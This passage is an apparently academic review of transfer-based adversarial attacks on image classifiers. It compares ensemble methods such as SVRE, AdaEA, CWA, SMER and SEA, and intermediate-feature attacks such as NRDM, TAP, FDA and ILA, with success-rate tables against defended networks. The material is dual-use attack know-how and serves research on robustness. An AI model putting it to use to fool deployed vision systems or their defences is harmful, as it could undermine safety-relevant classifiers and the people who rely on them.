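Without an adversarially trained source, CWA's gain on adversarially trained victims nearly disappears. CWA does worse than averaging on the transformers, although SAM alone does better. CWA still helps against ordinary CNNs, raising success on VGG-16 from 90.8% to 99.4%. The CSE component therefore seems to tailor the image to networks that resemble the sources.

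### SMER: keeping the disagreement

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue that SVRE and AdaEA discard useful differences between source models. If the models respond to different features, suppressing those differences may remove the perturbations that would have fooled an unfamiliar victim. This argument is compatible with the theory of Yao and colleagues, which splits the error in transfer into separate terms for the models' vulnerability and their diversity. However, the theory does not establish whether an attack should preserve disagreement between gradients at each step.

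SMER attacks the source models in sequence:

1. Make a working copy of the image and draw a random order in which each source model appears once per pass.
2. Multiply the current model's logits by its learned weight, compute the gradient of the loss, normalise it and add it to an inner momentum total.
3. Compute the loss of the weighted ensemble, called the reward, and adjust all the weights to increase it.
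4. Move the working copy by one sign step and continue with the next model.
5. After the last inner step, add the inner total to the outer momentum and take one sign step from the original image.

In the example, dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives (0.8, 0.2) for A and about (−0.67, 0.33) for B. If the gradients stayed constant and the inner momentum did not decay, one pass would sum them to (0.13, 0.53). Normalising nearly removes A's advantage on the first pixel value, but the sum there is still positive, so the final step is the same as with plain averaging. As with SVRE, any difference must come from computing later gradients at a changed image, but SMER does not correct those gradients towards the ensemble average.

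Tang and colleagues describe the weight updates as reinforcement learning, but in practice the attack runs gradient descent on the negative logarithm of the reward. The reward tends to be higher when models that the image already fools get more weight, because weighting their logits more raises the ensemble's loss.

SMER's learned weights also do not control how much each model contributes to the inner total. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) groups SMER with AdaEA as a method that adjusts model weights, but in SMER's published algorithm the weight multiplies the logits before the attack normalises the gradient. Normalising removes any factor that scales the whole gradient. A larger weight still makes that model's probabilities more extreme, which changes how its gradient combines the classes.

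The table gives average success rates (%) from SMER's tests with MI-FGSM. The source models were four CNNs, the same kind of set as in the SVRE experiments.

| Attack | Three adversarially trained CNNs | Six input-processing defences | Three robust ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 44.0 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| SVRE | 54.2 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| AdaEA | 37.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| SMER | 62.1 | 81.6 | 64.6 |

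SMER leads in every column, and AdaEA falls below averaging in two of them. The rates for averaging and SVRE on the adversarially trained CNNs and the input-processing defences match those of Xiong and colleagues to within rounding. Tang and colleagues probably reused them instead of rerunning the attacks, so differences in implementation may have affected the comparison. Against a defence that reduces colour depth, averaging and SVRE reach 39.7% and 43.4%, while AdaEA and SMER reach 69.8% and 83.2%. The results on robust ViTs are better evidence because Xiong and colleagues did not test those models. On them, SMER beats averaging by about 12 points with MI-FGSM and 25 points with a back-end that adds image transformations.

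### The four attacks in one benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested all four attacks with the same four source CNNs: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, with MI-FGSM as the default back-end. Their published means include success on the source models, but the table separates the sources from the nine victims (four transformers and five defences). All values are mean success rates in per cent.

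| Attack | Four sources | Four transformers | Five defences | Nine victims | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEA | 99.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 | 52.6 | 67.1 |
| Averaging | 99.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 |
| SVRE | 99.6 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| SMER | 96.0 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| CWA | 96.8 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 59.7 |

The text of the benchmark calls equal-weight averaging suboptimal and cites all four attacks as improvements on it. The results do not support this. Only AdaEA has a higher mean, by 0.3 points, and a single defence accounts for the whole lead. Against HGD, which removes noise from the image before classifying it, AdaEA reaches 66.3% and averaging 63.0%. The differences in the other twelve columns add up to zero. (One ensemble attack in the benchmark, MoreBayesian, does beat averaging clearly, at 74.1%, but it retrains its source model.)

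SMER moves ahead of SVRE when the source models are excluded, because its deficit comes partly from fooling those models less often. It is the best of the five attacks on transformers, as expected from its diversity argument, but by less than a percentage point. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on one victim's success rate is about 1.6 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. Using the same images for every attack makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the first four rows are still too close to rank with confidence.

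The benchmark does not directly contradict the original SVRE result. It uses all of its ordinary CNNs as source models, so it doesn't measure transfer to an unseen ordinary CNN, where SVRE gained 9.5 points. The small gain it reports for AdaEA also fits AdaEA's own ImageNet experiments, where the attack gained only about a point on CNN victims.

Other teams have tested SVRE enough to show how far the result can vary with the set-up. The last column gives SVRE's success rate minus that of averaging, in percentage points.

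| Test | Source models | Victims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | three CNNs | held-out CNN | +9.5 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | four ResNets | three transformers | +8.2 |
| Chen, Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | two CNNs, two ViTs | four CNNs, four ViTs | 0.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | four CNNs | four transformers | −0.2 |
| Chen, Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | two CNNs, two ViTs | four CNNs, four ViTs | −14.0 |

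The ImageNet test by Chen, Yin and colleagues used I-FGSM, and the others used MI-FGSM. Architecture alone cannot explain the spread, because two tests went from CNNs to transformers and their results differ by more than 8 points. The number of inner steps may explain part of it. Chen, Yin and colleagues gave SVRE 4 inner steps and called this its default. Xiong and colleagues used 4 inner steps per source model, which would be 16 for four models, and found that success peaked at about that number.

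### Do ten iterations disadvantage CWA?

CWA trails plain averaging by almost 15 points on the four transformers, which is too large a gap to be noise. The limit of ten steps probably doesn't explain it, although ten steps can be too few for some attacks and CWA's update is complicated. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also used ten steps in their experiments, and they report that CWA led the other attacks at every number of steps they tried, even when it ran for only five. Five steps of CWA use about as many gradients as ten steps of averaging, so the lead did not depend on extra computation.

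The step size is a more plausible cause. Chen, Zhang and colleagues moved each pixel value by 3.2/255, or about 0.0125, per step, and saw a sharp decline with steps below 0.01. The benchmark's common step size is 1.6/255, or about 0.006. Settings for individual attacks are in the accompanying code rather than the benchmark paper, so it is unclear from the paper whether CWA ran with the smaller step. One result does suggest that its step size suited CWA poorly, because CWA fooled ResNet-50, one of its own source models, only 87.1% of the time, against 99.4% for averaging.

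The choice of source models probably also matters. The benchmark's sources are all ordinary CNNs, and in CWA's original experiments, CWA did about 5 points worse than averaging on three transformers when the sources were all ResNets. With a more varied set of three Inception-type networks and a ResNet, it beat averaging on the same transformers, but by less than 2 points. Ordinary CNN sources could therefore explain why CWA gained nothing on transformers in the benchmark, but probably not the full 15-point deficit. Rerunning CWA with the same source models and a step of 3.2/255 would show how much of the remaining deficit comes from the step size.

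## How many source models to use, and which

SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER all try to improve transfer from a few source models. An attacker can also add more models, since many trained ImageNet classifiers are freely available online. Each added model normally requires another gradient computation at every step. Below, $T$ is the number of source models, written as $K$ in the earlier formulas.

### Equal gains from each doubling

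*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* tested ensembles of 1 to 64 source models, drawn at random from a pool of 64 CNNs and ViTs. The seven victims included Swin (a ViT that computes attention within local windows) and two newer kinds of CNN, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The targeted attacks aimed to make the victims classify 100 images as each of five classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. They combined CWA with a transformation that randomly alters the image's frequency content.

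Plotted against the logarithm of $T$, the success rates lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{success} = \alpha \log T + C$$

The slope $\alpha$ depends on the victim and the target class, and $C$ also depends on the attack's settings. Doubling an ensemble of any size adds $\alpha \log 2$. The paper reports an overall improvement of more than 30% on image classifiers. If that means 30 percentage points between 1 and 64 models, each of the six doublings adds 5 points. The first doubling takes one extra model, while the last takes 32, which add about 0.16 points each on average.

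The line fits loosely, with mean squared errors of 0.0023 to 0.0040 for the five target classes on a scale where full success is 1. A typical result is therefore 5 or 6 percentage points from the line, about as much as one doubling adds in the example. The growth over the whole range is clear, but other curves that flatten slowly could fit the data about as well as a logarithm. Seven victims are also weak support for the paper's claim that victims with the same architecture have the same slope.

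The law must also break down as success approaches 100%. In the untargeted tests, the researchers had to cut the budget to 2/255 because success would otherwise have reached 100% too soon to show a trend. Success also rose with $T$ against six defended victims, by more than 20% for adversarially trained networks and more than 70% for the denoising defence HGD. It rose similarly against multimodal models, which take both images and text.

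### A theorem with a different curve

The paper also contains a theorem about how fast the attack should improve. Let $\hat{x}$ be the image that minimises the average loss over the $T$ source models, and $x^*$ the image that minimises the expected loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the whole population of classifiers. If the source models are independent random draws from that population, then for the cross-entropy loss and large $T$,

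$$2T\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathcal{L}(x^*)\big) \to \chi^2_D$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $\chi^2_D$ is a chi-squared variable, whose mean is $D$. The excess loss is therefore about $D/(2T)$, which halves each time $T$ doubles.

Under the theorem, each doubling of the number of source models reduces the loss by half as much as the one before, whereas the law fitted to the experiments gives the same gain from every doubling. The theorem also gives much larger losses than the experiments, where they ranged from about 0 to 10. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the excess loss $D/(2T)$ is 1,176 with 64 source models and falls below 10 only with more than 7,500. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at both images, which may not be true when the perturbation budget stops the attack before it reaches a minimum.

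The researchers acknowledge that their models do not strictly meet the independence assumption, because all are public networks pretrained on ImageNet. Eight of the 64 are RegNets, seven are VGGs and six are EfficientNets, so about a third come from three families. The researchers treat the theorem as a sign that the attack converges, but not as directly connected to the measured success rates.

### Cancellation in large ensembles

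The fitted law did not hold for plain averaging. When the researchers ran MI-FGSM on 1 to 30 source models, the averaged gradient after ten steps shrank as the ensemble grew. They attribute this to gradient conflict and say it eventually stops the optimisation completely.

This can happen even when the gradients do not oppose one another. If $T$ gradients of length 1 are all perpendicular, their average has length $1/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.18 for 30 models. A step along the average changes each model's loss by only 0.18 times as much as an equal step along that model's own gradient. The small size of the average does not affect MI-FGSM, but the weak effect on each model would slow it down.

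MI-FGSM's success rose with $T$, but more slowly than the law predicts. SVRE and CWA did follow a straight line, so they may be more useful with dozens of source models than with the four in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where neither beat plain averaging.

For untargeted attacks, plain averaging can keep improving well past four models. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, MI-FGSM with averaged logits fooled eight victim models an average of 72.6% of the time with 4 source models and 93.2% with 20. The budget was 16/255, twice that of the scaling experiment. An untargeted attack only has to move the input out of the true class's region, so a direction that works weakly against each model may be enough.

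### Strength and disagreement

Yao and colleagues offer a theory of what makes an ensemble image transfer. They define its transferability error as the highest expected loss that any image within the budget could cause, minus the expected loss that this image causes. Both expectations run over the whole population of models. For two classes labelled −1 and 1 and a squared loss, the expected loss splits into two parts:

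$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x')-y)^2\big] = \big(\bar{f}(x')-y\big)^2 + \text{Var}\big(f(x')\big)$$

Here $\bar{f}(x')$ is the models' average output. The first term, which they call vulnerability, is the loss of the average model. The second, diversity, is the variance of the models' outputs on the adversarial image. Increasing either term reduces the transferability error. They conclude that an attacker should choose source models that are strong and diverse, but warn that maximising both isn't feasible in practice.

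However, a higher expected loss does not always mean a higher success rate. The table shows two images of class 1 and a population of two models, each of which predicts class 1 when its output is positive.

| Image | Outputs | Vulnerability | Diversity | Expected loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 and −0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 |
| B | −1.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |

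Image B has the lower transferability error because its outputs vary more, but it fools only one of the models.

The proven upper bound on the transferability error has two parts. The first grows with the complexity of the models and, for simple networks, falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of source models. The second is $\sqrt{(a + b \ln H)/T}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $H$ measures how far the models are from independent. For independent models, $H$ is 1 and this part also falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If each new model is close to a copy of an earlier one, $\ln H$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and the bound stops improving.

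Yao and colleagues tested the theory on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). They trained 54 networks with one to three hidden or convolutional layers, combined up to 18 of them in one attack, and used a ResNet-18 as the victim. Success rose with the number of source models. Diversity contributed little to the expected loss. The variance of the outputs was about a tenth of the loss as the attack progressed. As the ensemble grew on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term and sometimes fell. In these tests, larger ensembles worked mainly because their images did more damage to the average model. Mixing architectures could still help by increasing vulnerability without increasing the variance.

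### Unfamiliar victims and repeated attempts

The choice of victim models can make an ensemble attack look more effective than it is. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The source models resemble the victim in architecture in the homogeneous settings and come from other families in the heterogeneous ones. Another group of settings uses victims built to resist attack. Most of the attacks had originally used three or four source models, though one used 20.

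Success was high in the homogeneous settings and fell sharply when the source models came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between source and victim, more than the design of the attack, explains most of the gains that earlier papers reported. Existing methods did worse than simple baselines, such as plain averaging, in every kind of setting. The results leave attacks on robust victims an open problem. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) had already objected that researchers mostly test such attacks against weak defences.

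Many of the methods in the comparison also query the victim and use its answers to refine the attack. For example, the method in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives each source model a weight and makes an image by minimising the weighted loss. If the image fails on the victim, the method raises and lowers one weight, makes a new image for each change, and keeps the weights that did better on the victim. With 20 source models, targeted success on VGG-19 rose from 54% for the first image to 96% within 50 queries.

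The sources in that test included VGG-13 and VGG-16, which are close relatives of the victim. The method also both adjusts the weights and tries many different images, and either could have raised the success rate. Repeated attempts help even without feedback. If each image had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 90% of the time. Attempts on the same photograph are not independent, so the true benefit would be smaller.

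Brau and colleagues separated the two causes by querying the victim only to check whether an image had worked, without updating the weights. This did better than refinement, which never improved on plain averaging. In another experiment that fits this result, Cai and colleagues tuned a series of images against VGG-19 and then tried them one after another on other networks. Success on a large ViT rose from 18% with the first image to 63% by the end of the series, although they had made the images without using the ViT's outputs.

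### Choosing the source models

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture cannot choose source models from the same family, but can use models from more than one family. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* compares four source models from one CNN family with a mixed set containing one model from each family. The table gives average success rates in per cent for MI-FGSM and the time taken to attack 1,000 images. It leaves out two CNN victims that were also source models in some rows.

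| Source models | Two ViTs | Four defences | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 44.6 | 60.5 | 2.6 |
| Four ResNets | 51.3 | 72.7 | 1.8 |
| Four DPNs | 54.9 | 73.7 | 6.4 |
| Four DenseNets | 57.3 | 76.1 | 3.1 |
| One of each | 59.8 | 77.9 | 4.5 |

The mixed set beats the average single-family set by 7 to 8 points but the DenseNets by only about 2. The choice of family makes a larger difference, since the VGGs and the DenseNets are 13 to 16 points apart. Mixing is therefore useful mainly because it avoids relying on a poor family. Adding a close relative of the existing sources also helped. Going from three source models to four raised the average over these six victims by 4 to 6 points in every family, and by about 6 in the mixed set.

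Some models are also much better sources than others. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, tested 48 networks in every pairing of source and victim. They measured how far an image had to move along the perturbation's direction before it fooled the victim, instead of fixing the budget. A score of 1 means the transferred attack needs as little distortion as an attack with full access to the victim. A score of 0 means it needs as much as an attack that finds its perturbation through 2,000 queries, and a negative score means it needs more.

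The table gives scores for an attack with random resizing and padding, without any source from the victim's own family.

| How the sources were chosen | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By similarity to the victim | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By transfer to the other candidates | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| By both | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

A single random source model did worse on average than the query attack. Three random sources did slightly better than one carefully chosen source, so a small ensemble removes much of the risk of choosing a bad one. Maho and colleagues measured a source's similarity to the victim by the agreement between the two models' predictions, which they estimated by querying the victim with 200 ordinary images. Testing each adversarial image on the other candidate models worked better and requires no queries to the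 victim. Adding the similarity measure to this test improved the score by only 0.02.

A few carefully selected source models can work better than a larger ensemble of poor ones. Against one small transformer, three selected sources scored 0.56, while 20 random ones scored 0.47. This result comes from a single victim model.

### What an extra model costs

The usual ensemble attack runs every source model at every step, so 20 models need five times as many gradients as 4. Cai and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds to make one adversarial image with 4 source models, 9.6 seconds with 10, and 18 seconds with 20.

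An attack can use a large pool without the extra computation by running only a few of its models at each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* introduces the selective ensemble attack (SEA), which draws 4 of 20 models at random at each step. Each model has a 0.8 chance of missing a given step and a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of missing all ten steps, so the attack uses about 18 of the 20 models on average. It computes no more gradients than an attack on 4 fixed models. Momentum carries the influence of earlier models into later steps.

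The table gives average success rates in per cent over the same eight victims for three of the back-ends in the paper.

| Back-end | Same 4 models | 4 drawn from 20 | All 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Random resizing and padding | 86.5 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| Random frequency changes, 20 copies | 92.6 | 95.9 | 97.7 |

Drawing new models at each step achieves 15.8 points of the full ensemble's 20.6-point gain with MI-FGSM, but only 4.1 points of its 10.3-point gain with resizing and padding.

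The larger pool also helped more than a more sophisticated way of combining four models. SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER, each with four fixed source models, reached between 73.2% and 80.4% with the MI-FGSM back-end. SMER, the best of them, took 93 minutes for the 1,000 images, while SEA took 6 minutes. Adding models was also a more efficient use of computation than adding altered copies of the image. MI-FGSM on all 20 models computes 20 gradients per step and reaches 93.2%. The frequency-based attack uses 20 altered copies for each of 4 models, so it computes 80 gradients per step, and it reaches 92.6%.

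All 20 source models were CNNs, so these figures don't show what adding a ViT to the pool would do. Transfer can also be improved without a large pool. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, 2025) reports that its attack, using only one source model, had a success rate 19.1 points above that of the best earlier method in a comparison that included ensembles.

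If an untargeted attack runs only a few models at each step, adding another reasonably good model to a pool of fewer than about 20 is worthwhile because it adds almost no computation. Beyond about 20 models, success with SEA grew more slowly. Running the whole pool at every step makes sense mainly when the last few percentage points of success matter. With MI-FGSM, it cuts the failure rate from 11.6% to 6.8% but takes five times the computation. Targeted attacks can gain more from large ensembles, since their success was still rising at 64 models, but each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of models.

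## Pushing intermediate features away from their clean values

An ensemble attack reduces overfitting by adding source models, while an intermediate-layer attack can keep a single source model and change the objective. The attacker picks a hidden layer and adjusts the pixels to increase the distance between that layer's features and their values on the clean image. If the objective contains only this distance, the layers after the chosen one do not affect the gradient, so the image cannot overfit to them.

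### The shared-features premise

These attacks assume that different networks respond to a perturbation more similarly in their middle layers than near their outputs, even though all ImageNet classifiers have the same 1,000 outputs. A pixel change that disturbs the middle layers of one network should therefore also disturb those of another. A change found using the output loss may work only because of how the source network's last layers combine their inputs.

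In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) took the idea from research on transfer learning. That research had found that features learned on one dataset are useful for similar data and become more specialised to particular classes in deeper layers. These findings are indirect evidence, because they do not test how separately trained networks respond to the same perturbation.

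Two later papers directly measured how intermediate layers respond to an attack. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) estimated the probability of the attack's target class from each layer's features alone, and recorded how much the perturbation raised it. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) used the same measure with a ResNet-50 as the source and a DenseNet-121 as the victim. A momentum attack on the output had very different effects in the two networks. An attack on one hidden layer disrupted the middle layers of both networks much more than the momentum attack did. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* reports that perturbations that strongly affect one architecture's mid-level features also affect another's, even when the second network was trained on different data for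 a different task.

### Three attacks on feature distance

Let $F_l(x)$ be the list of feature values at layer $l$ for image $x$. The simplest objective is the distance between the adversarial and clean features:

$$\max_{x'} \; \|F_l(x') - F_l(x)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The neural representation distortion method (NRDM), from *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2018), pushes intermediate features away from their clean values without using labels or class probabilities. At the clean image, the distance from the clean features is zero and there is no gradient to follow, so the attack starts by adding random noise.

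Naseer and colleagues used their attack, NRDM, on a middle layer of VGG-16 with a budget of 16/255. The resulting images lowered Inception-v3's accuracy to 5.1%, compared with 16.9% for MI-FGSM and 12.9% for random resizing and padding. NRDM ran for 100 steps and the other two attacks for ten, but those two had already levelled off by then. The NRDM images also reduced an object detector's mean average precision from 53.8% to 5.2%. NRDM was weaker than MI-FGSM against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial images from several networks, leaving an accuracy of 54.2% compared with 42.5%. Naseer and colleagues also found that ResNet and Inception networks did not offer enough distortion to serve as sources for this kind of attack.

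Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), an attack from 2018, keeps the class loss and adds two terms to it. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, maximise

$$L(f(x'),y) + \lambda \sum_{l} \|\phi(F_l(x')) - \phi(F_l(x))\|_2 + \eta \sum_i \big|\big(w * (x'-x)\big)_i\big|$$

The second term sums the feature distances over many layers. The function $\phi$ replaces each feature value by its square root, keeping the sign, so that a few large values do not dominate. On features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a rise from 0 to 0.19 counts as 0.44, while an equal rise from 0.81 to 1 counts as 0.1. In the third term, $w*$ averages the perturbation over small neighbourhoods. The term is large when neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, so it favours smooth perturbations, which a network's filters are less likely to average away.

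Adversarial examples crafted with TAP on Inception-v3 reduced the accuracy of Inception-v4 to 22.1%, compared with 47.3% for MI-FGSM and 67.7% for I-FGSM. Removing TAP's terms one at a time showed that the feature distance greatly lowered the accuracy of most ordinary networks but had little effect on adversarially trained ones, where the smoothing term had more effect.

With VGG-16 as the source, TAP still beat I-FGSM on adversarially trained victims but was no better on most ordinary networks. Zhou and colleagues note that VGG-16's loss gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those of more complex networks. With a fixed $\lambda$, the class loss would then dominate the feature term. NRDM has no class loss, which may be why it did so well with VGG-16 as the source.

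The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) of Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, controls the direction in which each feature moves. (The two 2020 papers above use the same abbreviation for a different method.) At each position in a feature map, it compares every channel's clean value with the average over all channels. Values above the average probably support the current prediction, so the attack lowers them and raises the rest:

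$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_l \Big( \log \|F_l^{\text{low}}(x')\|_2 - \log \|F_l^{\text{high}}(x')\|_2 \Big)$$

The labels "low" and "high" refer to the clean values and stay fixed during the attack. Suppose four channels have the values (8, 6, 1, 1) at one position. Doubling all four moves the features a distance of 10.1, which increases the NRDM objective but leaves the FDA score unchanged. Changing them to (1, 1, 8, 6) instead moves the features only slightly further, a distance of 12.2, but raises the FDA score from about −2 to about 2.

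Ganeshan and colleagues found that attacks on the output leave much of the clean image's information in the hidden layers. Images they reconstructed from the features of adversarial examples looked very similar to those reconstructed from clean features. FDA removed much of this information. In a ResNet-152, the cosine distance between clean and adversarial features just before the classification layer was 0.81 for FDA and 0.37 to 0.60 for three attacks on the output. The main experiments measure damage to the network that supplied the gradients, so they provide little evidence about transfer.

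### When features move but the class does not

A large movement in feature space need not change the prediction. Suppose a layer has two features, and the later layers give the true class a margin of 20 over its nearest rival. The margin falls by 3 for each unit added to the first feature and by 4 for each unit added to the second. Three movements of length 5 then have very different effects:

| Movement | Fall in margin | Margin left | Misclassified? |
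|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | −5 | yes |
| (5, 0) | 15 | 5 | no |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 20 | no |

A distance objective scores all three equally. A middle layer of a ResNet-50 has about 400,000 feature values, so it has far more directions that barely affect the class.

The Activation Attack of Inkawhich and colleagues chooses a direction by using a second image. It was originally a targeted attack, which minimises the distance between the features of the attacked image and those of an image $x_t$ from the target class:

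$$\min_{x'} \; \|F_l(x') - F_l(x_t)\|_2$$

The objective contains no class loss. Inkawhich and colleagues state that it assumes that moving the features will change the classification, that different networks learn similar features, and that the target class lies in a similar direction in both networks' feature spaces. On CIFAR-10, using the best layer of a DenseNet-121 source, the attack made a ResNet-50 victim predict the target class 32.6 percentage points more often than the targeted momentum attack did.

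The attack did much worse in the ImageNet comparison by Zhao and colleagues, where any wrong class counted as a success. The baseline was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is nearly the same as I-FGSM but often starts from a random point within the budget. The table gives success rates in per cent for images made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
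|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Activation Attack | 61.8 | 64.1 | 43.5 | 26.1 |
| TAP | 77.0 | 77.6 | 50.3 | 28.0 |

The Activation Attack is clearly worse than PGD on two of the three CNNs, level on the third and somewhat better on the ViT. Zhao and colleagues ran the attack for 50 steps to let it converge and used the layer that worked best, so a poor choice of layer does not explain this. They attribute the results to the lack of a class loss. NRDM's success with VGG-16 as the source model shows that an attack can work without a class loss, but perhaps only with a suitable source.

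### The Intermediate Level Attack

In the two-feature example, the best direction to move the features is (3, 4). In a real network, the best direction changes as the features move, and the victim's best direction is unknown. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) uses an ordinary adversarial image as a guide to the direction. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) reasoned that such an image does not move the features in the best direction for transfer, but that the direction must be useful because the image transfers far better than random noise.

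The attack has two stages:

1. Run an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM on the source model to get an adversarial image $x'$.
2. Record how it moved the features at the chosen layer, $\Delta' = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$. This is the guide direction.
3. Go back to the clean image and start a new adversarial image $x''$, whose feature movement is $\Delta'' = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$.
4. Take sign steps that reduce the projection loss, clipping to the pixel budget after each:

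$$L_{\text{ILA}} = -\,\Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$$

Minimising this loss maximises the dot product of the new movement with the guide. The dot product equals the length of the new movement along the guide direction multiplied by the guide's length, which is constant.

With a guide of (3, 4), the movement (5, 0) scores 5 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 15, while (3, 4), which also has length 5, scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. A movement of (6, 8), twice as far in the guide direction, scores 50. Extra length can also make up for a worse direction, so (10, 0) scores 30, more than the guide itself. A movement of (−8, 6) is just as long as (10, 0) but scores 0 because it is perpendicular to the guide.

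This compromise would achieve little in pixel space, where the budget limits how far the image can move. The features have no such limit. Two perturbations within the same pixel budget can move a hidden layer's features by very different amounts, so the second stage can improve on the first.

Huang and colleagues tested ILA on four CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. They compared 20 steps of an ordinary attack with ten steps of the same attack followed by ten of ILA. With MI-FGSM as the ordinary attack, ILA lowered the victim's accuracy further in all 12 pairings of source and victim, by 3 to 10 percentage points and by 6.4 on average. For example, GoogLeNet's accuracy on adversarial examples made with ResNet-18 fell from 45.1% to 37.7%. ILA also improved on TAP in every pairing, although that comparison used the layers that worked best on each victim.

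A second version of the loss scores length and direction separately, with a weight $\alpha$ to balance them. With the best $\alpha$, it lowered accuracy by about one more point, but that value differed between victims, so an attacker without access to the victim could not choose it reliably.

The gains were larger on ImageNet. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, ILA fooled DenseNet-121 94.5% of the time and Inception-v3 72.3%, well above every other attack in the table. Some of this advantage could come from a larger overall perturbation within the same per-pixel limit. Their image-quality scores imply that ILA's average squared pixel change was about 1.5 times PGD's. But the Activation Attack's was about 1.4 times PGD's and MI-FGSM's about twice PGD's, and both transferred less well than ILA, so the size of the pixel change cannot account for most of ILA's advantage.

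### ILA++: fitting the direction by regression

ILA takes its guide from the last image of the first stage and discards the earlier ones. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) found that earlier images could be better guides. On CIFAR-100, ILA transferred best when the first stage stopped after about ten steps. Guides from 100 steps were worse, probably because they had overfitted to the source model. Their method, later called ILA++, uses the images from every step.

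Let $h_t$ be the layer's features after $t$ steps of the first stage and $\ell_t$ the classification loss at that point. ILA++ looks for a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, that predicts the loss from the feature movement:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{t=0}^{p} \big(w \cdot (h_t - h_0) - \ell_t\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_2^2$$

This is ridge regression, and the last term keeps the weights small. The second stage then maximises $\Delta'' \cdot w$, so $w$ replaces ILA's guide. In effect, a linear function stands in for all the layers after the chosen one.

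With $p = 10$, there are 11 data points to determine hundreds of thousands of weights, so the regularising term has a strong influence on the answer. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the direction of $w$ approaches a simple sum of the recorded movements, each multiplied by its loss:

$$w \propto \sum_{t} \ell_t\,(h_t - h_0)$$

If an early step moves the features by (2, 1) with a loss of 2, and the final step moves them by (3, 4) with a loss of 6, the sum is 2 × (2, 1) + 6 × (3, 4) = (22, 26). This direction lies between the two movements but closer to the later one, which had the higher loss. With only the final step, the method reduces to ILA. Li, Guo and Chen used the limit of infinite $\lambda$ in most of their experiments, after finding that it achieved 79.38% success on CIFAR-100, against 79.55% for the best finite $\lambda$. The two methods took almost exactly the same time to run.

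*An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether the length or the direction of the movement matters more. The table gives average success rates (%) on ten CNNs, with a ResNet-50 as the source.

| Attack | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.5 | 48.4 |
| ILA | 60.0 | 87.5 |
| ILA++ | 63.4 | 88.6 |
| ILA++, rewarding direction only | 25.7 | 31.5 |
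| ILA++, guide fitted to random pixel noise | 21.3 | 51.1 |
| ILA++, guide fitted to random feature noise | 12.3 | 35.0 |

Most of the improvement over I-FGSM comes from ILA's basic idea. The regression adds 3.4 points at the smaller budget and about one point at the larger. The attack in the fourth row does worse than I-FGSM. It divides the feature movement by its length, so moving the features further does not increase its objective.

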